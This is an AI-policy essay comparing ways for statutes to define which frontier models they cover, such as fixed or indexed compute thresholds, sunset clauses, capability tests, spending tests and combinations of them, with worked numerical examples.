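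A developer planning its next model could not tell from this episode what would trigger another letter. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute, so outsiders had reason to ask whether Commerce would have treated another company the same way.

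In January 2025, Commerce published a numerical threshold when it issued a control on the weights of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the control in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Without a number, nothing could drift in the usual sense, but companies had to guess where the line was.

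De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that the government could publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and use classified tests in the review. Export rules have long treated encryption in a similar way, with public limits, such as key length, and secret methods of assessment.

### Conditions that make delegation work

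The three American cases failed in different ways:

| | Deadline | If the agency did nothing | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's investor tests | Review every four years, with no duty to change anything | Old amounts stayed | Published |
| OSHA's chemical limits | None for updating the 1971 limits | Old limits stayed | Published, but the court demanded more evidence for each substance |
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic | None for lifting the controls | Controls stayed | Private letter, with no published standard |

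The SEC's record suggests that a deadline for reviewing a number achieves little by itself. The statute should require the agency to decide by a fixed date and specify what happens if it doesn't. SB 1047 set a date, but if the agency had missed it, the old number would have stayed in place.

A stronger default would change the number if the agency did nothing. For example, a statute could set the threshold at 10^26 operations for 2027 and at 5 × 10^25 from 2028, unless the agency published a decision choosing another figure between 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. People who wanted to keep 10^26 would then have to persuade the agency to act, and the fixed range would limit how much the agency could surprise developers. The same default should apply if a court strikes down the agency's choice. After OSHA lost in court, it could enforce only its limits from 1971.

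The agency also needs a purpose specific enough for it to judge when the number is wrong. It could justify raising the threshold every year if the purpose were to cover "models at the frontier", but could justify lowering it if the purpose were to cover "models that materially increase the risk of mass casualties". Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause for this reason, and because it stops an agency from extending a law about extreme risks to everyday chatbots. If legislators also want to protect small companies, they should say how much weight to give that aim.

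If the agency publishes its reasons, developers can anticipate its next decision, and courts and legislators can more easily spot favouritism. The agency should explain which models its number is likely to miss or wrongly include, even if it keeps individual compute figures confidential. But the law shouldn't require proof about each model, because a single lawsuit could then delay the number for years.

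All of these arrangements depend on people who can do the analysis. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the confusion of June 2026 partly on a failure to hire experts in advance, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system". An agency that must set a new number every year needs a permanent team, access to developers' figures and the ability to test models itself. If legislators won't pay for that, the default in the statute will in effect remain the threshold, so they should choose it as carefully as they would without an agency.

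## Can a threshold adjust itself, or be replaced?

The fallback in a statute can be a single number, a formula that changes the number every year (called indexing), or an expiry date that forces a new vote. Legislators can also use a different test, such as what the model can do or how much its developer spends on research.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for the expert group that Governor Newsom asked for advice around the time he vetoed SB 1047. They offer three practical questions for comparing such tests: how early a developer can find out whether the law applies to it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. SB 53's yearly review later included nearly the same three. But the report starts from the law's purpose, so a test that does well on all three can still be a poor choice if it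 has little to do with the risk.

Verification matters most where companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. An earlier New York rule on AI left that decision to companies, and many published nothing. Nobody could tell whether they had broken the rule or concluded that it didn't apply.

### A merger threshold that changes every year

American companies planning a large merger must notify the federal antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. When Congress created this rule in 1976, the main threshold was a deal value of $15 million. It stayed there until 2001, while consumer prices roughly tripled, so the rule came to cover much smaller deals in real terms. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments from 2005, in line with changes in gross national product, the total value of what a country's residents produce.

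The first adjustment raised the threshold to $53.1 million. The latest raised it to $133.9 million in February 2026, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). The commission announces the new figures in a two-page notice, and they take effect 30 days later without a vote in Congress. The threshold rises in most years but not in recessions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

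Congress still had to choose the index, and the choice made a large difference. Consumer prices rose by only about 75% over the period, so a threshold tied to them would now be a little under $90 million. The same notice does use consumer prices to adjust the filing fees.

Indexing works here because hardly anyone disputes GNP. Government statisticians calculate it for many purposes besides merger law, using published methods and a huge amount of data. A company planning a merger cannot noticeably change it.

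### Why AI has no such index

The obvious index for a compute threshold is algorithmic progress. If developers needed half as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability, the law would halve the threshold. But no government office publishes a measure of this progress, and researchers' estimates differ widely.

Suppose a law starts at 10^26 operations and lowers the number once a year. The table shows the result if the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months or every 17:

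| Years after the start | 8-month halving time | 17-month halving time | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 |

After three years, a model trained with 10^25 operations is well above the threshold based on the faster estimate and well below the one based on the slower estimate. Its developer would have a good reason to pay for experts who favour the slower estimate, while safety groups would cite the faster one, turning a technical disagreement into a dispute about who has to obey the law. Both rates are consistent with the work of Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate was close to 8 months and whose pooled range extended past 17.

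More data would help, but much of it belongs to the companies the law would regulate. A developer that kept its most efficient methods secret would make measured progress look slower, which would keep the threshold higher. Estimates also come out late, so a figure based on models up to 2023 would have missed any acceleration in 2026. Finally, someone has to decide which capability to hold constant, because methods that improve text prediction may improve hacking ability by a different amount.

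Indexing also makes over-coverage worse. If 10^26 operations cost about $46 million in 2026 and computation gets cheaper at the rate Epoch AI assumes, a run at the indexed threshold would cost about $5 million in 2029 at the slower indexing rate and less than $1 million at the faster one. Some university laboratories could afford that, so the law would need a separate test to exempt them.

Legislators could avoid the index by writing a schedule into the statute, for example one that halves the threshold every January. Developers would know the numbers years in advance. The schedule would be a guess, but after three years it could still be closer than a fixed number:

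| True halving time | Threshold needed to track capability | Scheduled threshold, 1.25 × 10^25 | Fixed threshold, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.8 times too high | 23 times too high |
| 17 months | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.8 times too low | 4.3 times too high |

This assumes the law's goal is to keep covering models of a given capability. If legislators mainly want to spare small companies, a falling threshold works against that goal.

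Another option is to leave the threshold alone and adjust each model's operation count for its developer's efficiency. In the earlier example, model A used 6 × 10^25 operations with methods five times as efficient as B's. Its adjusted total would be 3 × 10^26, so the law would cover it and A would rank above B. But to find the factor of five, a regulator would have to compare what the two models can do, and it would then hardly need the operation count.

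Every version of indexing keeps the same metric. If developers get more of a model's ability from inference compute, even a perfectly adjusted training-compute threshold will miss that added ability. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that lawmakers provide a way to replace the metric as well as the number.

### Measuring against the leaders

A relative threshold, like the one Kumar and Manning tried in their forecasts, rises with the size of the largest training run, so the number of models above it stays fairly steady. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, a threshold set at one tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25.

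But one company can then change everyone's obligations. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 and exempt nearly every model known in 2026, even if the new model wasn't very good. Other developers would also have trouble knowing whether the law covered their models, because companies seldom publish their training compute.

An agency could solve part of this by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing one threshold each January. It could also use the median of the five largest runs instead of the maximum. Suppose those runs took 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 × 10^26 operations. The median is 2 × 10^26, so a threshold set at a tenth of it would be 2 × 10^25. If the leader then trained a model with ten times as much compute, the five largest runs would be 50, 5, 3, 2 and 2 × 10^26. The threshold would rise only to 3 × 10^25, whereas one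 based on the maximum would rise tenfold.

The deeper problem with a relative threshold is that a model does not become safe because other companies have built better ones. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be dangerous in 2028 unless defences have improved. A relative threshold therefore suits a law meant to monitor frontier models much better than a law about catastrophic harm.

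Lawmakers can also compare a model with the most capable models instead of the largest. The EU defines high-impact capabilities this way, but the wording matters. In 2023 the British government defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models". Its 2024 definition dropped "today's", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes that this lets the frontier move as models improve. The comparison still needs tests that both developers and regulators accept.

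Senator Becker's California bill, as Focal News describes it, includes another relative test, a quarterly adjusted cap on the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could spend on self-improving AI. A test limited to five laboratories cannot grow to cover 200 companies, and a cap on a share does not become outdated when total computing power rises. But somebody has to define "fastest", and the sixth laboratory could be as dangerous as the fifth. The official announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, confirms the bill but mentions neither the caps nor the quarterly adjustments. The bill would not change SB 53's threshold for training compute.

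### Making the number expire

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It requires no measurement. It also changes who benefits when legislators do nothing, because the law's supporters can no longer assume it will stay in force.

An expiry date also creates a risk that the law will lapse. Congress gave its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" a ten-year limit, and the ban ended in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. An AI law with the same kind of clause could expire because legislators ran out of time to renew it. Each renewal would also reopen negotiations over fines, audits and incident reports. Legislators might also renew the old threshold without reviewing it, much as Congress kept patching the alternative minimum tax for a year or two at a time.

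A narrower clause would apply only to the number and leave the rest of the law in force. As with the changing default suggested for agencies, the threshold could fall from 10^26 to 10^25 on 1 January 2030 unless the legislature chose another figure first. Developers would know the date and the default figure, but not whether the legislature would act at the last minute.

### Testing what the model can do

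Capability tests measure the dangers these laws address more directly than compute thresholds do. A legislature could cover any model that finds more than a certain share of the software vulnerabilities in a standard test, or that gives a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. A cheap distilled model would then count as a frontier model if it had the relevant ability.

American product law already uses laboratory tests in a similar way. It limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which any competent laboratory can measure. An AI model's score depends much more on how it is tested. A model might find 20% of the vulnerabilities in one attempt and 60% with a hundred attempts and better tools. If the legal limit is 50%, whether the law covers the model depends on the testing rules. The developer knows the model best but has an incentive not to try very hard to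 get a high score.

Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, so they also cannot trigger duties that apply before training, such as securing the computers that will hold the model's weights.

Capability tests can become outdated too. Once most models answer nearly every question correctly, a test no longer distinguishes the most capable models from the others, and developers may train models on leaked questions. The agency would have to keep writing new tests and decide each time which score matched the old limit.

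The Center for Data Innovation proposed in August 2026 that Congress give this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The agency would consult the private sector, write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and update it regularly. By contrast, the draft Great American AI Act copied California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

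This proposal would handle efficient and distilled models much better than a compute count does. But the think tank also wants the category to stay small, and the two aims may conflict. If 200 models can help with a serious cyberattack, a definition based on that ability has to cover all 200. Congress would need to tell the agency whether to cover every model with the dangerous ability or limit the number of models.

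Koessler and colleagues considered going further and regulating by estimated risk, as other industries do. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. An equivalent for AI might limit how much a model can raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

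A limit on estimated risk is in principle the best test, because it measures what the law is trying to prevent. But estimates of AI risk were still very unreliable, and a company that had to stay below a limit would be tempted to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

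### Looking at the company instead

A law can also cover a developer because of its revenue, workforce or research spending. Companies know these figures early, and auditors already check many of them. If the law then applies to all of the company's advanced models, a model trained more efficiently is still covered. A test like this could have covered the Claude models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in 2026.

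Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advise against using ordinary measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a very influential model. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by headcount, whereas a bank or oil company with 100,000 employees might run only a few AI experiments.

A threshold based on spending on AI research avoids some of these mistakes. It covers a start-up with large investments and few sales, and leaves out an oil company that only uses AI. Anthropic's June 2026 framework includes such a test, set at $1 billion a year. But companies have some freedom to decide which salaries and computers count as AI research. A small company could also distil a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion, so spending is better evidence of whether a company can afford to comply than of whether its models are dangerous.

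### Comparing and combining the tests

| Design | When a developer knows its status | How simple it is | Whether outsiders can verify it | How well it tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute number | Before training | Simple | Partly, from computing providers' records | Poorly, and less well as methods improve |
| Indexed compute number | Before training, if the yearly figure is out | Simple for developers, hard for whoever calculates the index | Same for the count; the index needs companies' data | Better than a fixed number if the index is right |
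| Relative to the largest runs | Once an agency publishes the leaders' figures | Fairly simple | Only with several companies' data | Tracks scale, not danger |
| Number with a sunset | Before training, until the expiry date | Simple | Same as a fixed number | Depends on the next vote |
| Capability test | During or after training | Hard | Yes, with access to the model | Best, if the tests are good |
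| Revenue or research spending | Before training | Fairly simple | Mostly, from audited accounts | Poorly |

No design does well on every criterion, so most serious proposals combine several. Their effect then depends on whether a model must meet all the tests or only one.

Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the law covers only models that meet both tests, it misses 36% of the dangerous models but catches just 1% of the harmless ones. If either test is enough, it misses 4% of the dangerous models and catches 19% of the harmless ones:

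1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and 0.2² = 0.04

0.1² = 0.01 and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19

In practice, errors in compute and revenue tests tend to occur together, because both tests can miss a small company's distilled model. The calculation still shows the direction of each choice's effect. California, New York and Illinois require both high compute and high revenue for their heavier duties, which keeps costs down but misses more models. The EU takes the other approach, letting the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold.

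Legislators can also set different thresholds for different kinds of model. President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general one. This helps with a weakness Bommasani and colleagues identify, that text, image and other kinds of model need very different amounts of compute.

The tests can also follow one another, as their results become available:

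1. Before training, a developer that expects to exceed a compute threshold tells the agency.
2. Before release, it tests the model for dangerous capabilities. A poor score ends most of its duties, and a high one requires safeguards.
3. After release, a very large number of users brings further duties, such as monitoring for widespread harm.

EU law already applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user threshold for AI should only add duties, not exempt models with few users, because a terrorist needs just one copy. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, may not know how many users they have.

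### The case for keeping a fixed number

A fixed compute number is a good first step in a sequence like this. Developers know it before they train, nobody has to agree on an index, and there is no yearly estimate to challenge in court. Covering a harmless model by mistake also costs little, because the developer needs only to submit a notice and run a round of tests. If 165 models exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, and each notice took $10,000 of staff time, the notices would cost less than $2 million in total. The tests would cost more, but a developer with a clearly weak model could use a short version.

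Because mistakes are cheap, legislators can set the number low enough to leave room for better methods. Suppose a dangerous model takes at least 10^26 operations today and the threshold is 10^25. Developers would need to become ten times more efficient before such a model could fall below it, which takes about 3.3 halvings:

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3

That is a little over two years at a halving time of 8 months and nearly five at 17 months. The number would still need updating eventually, but a late update would do less harm.

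Bommasani and colleagues similarly conclude that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a low-effort way to find developers who deserve a closer look. Experts who commented on their draft disagreed about whether such thresholds were worth having, but all who discussed the thresholds accepted that they had serious flaws.

The best objection to using compute as a first filter is that dangerous models it misses may go unnoticed. A distilled model trained with 10^24 operations would never reach the capability test, however dangerous it was. The law therefore needs another way to select models for testing, such as an agency's power to demand tests of a particular model, or a rule covering every advanced model from a large developer.

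The three state laws have no such route, so they do not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if its developer's tests show it can help someone make a biological weapon.
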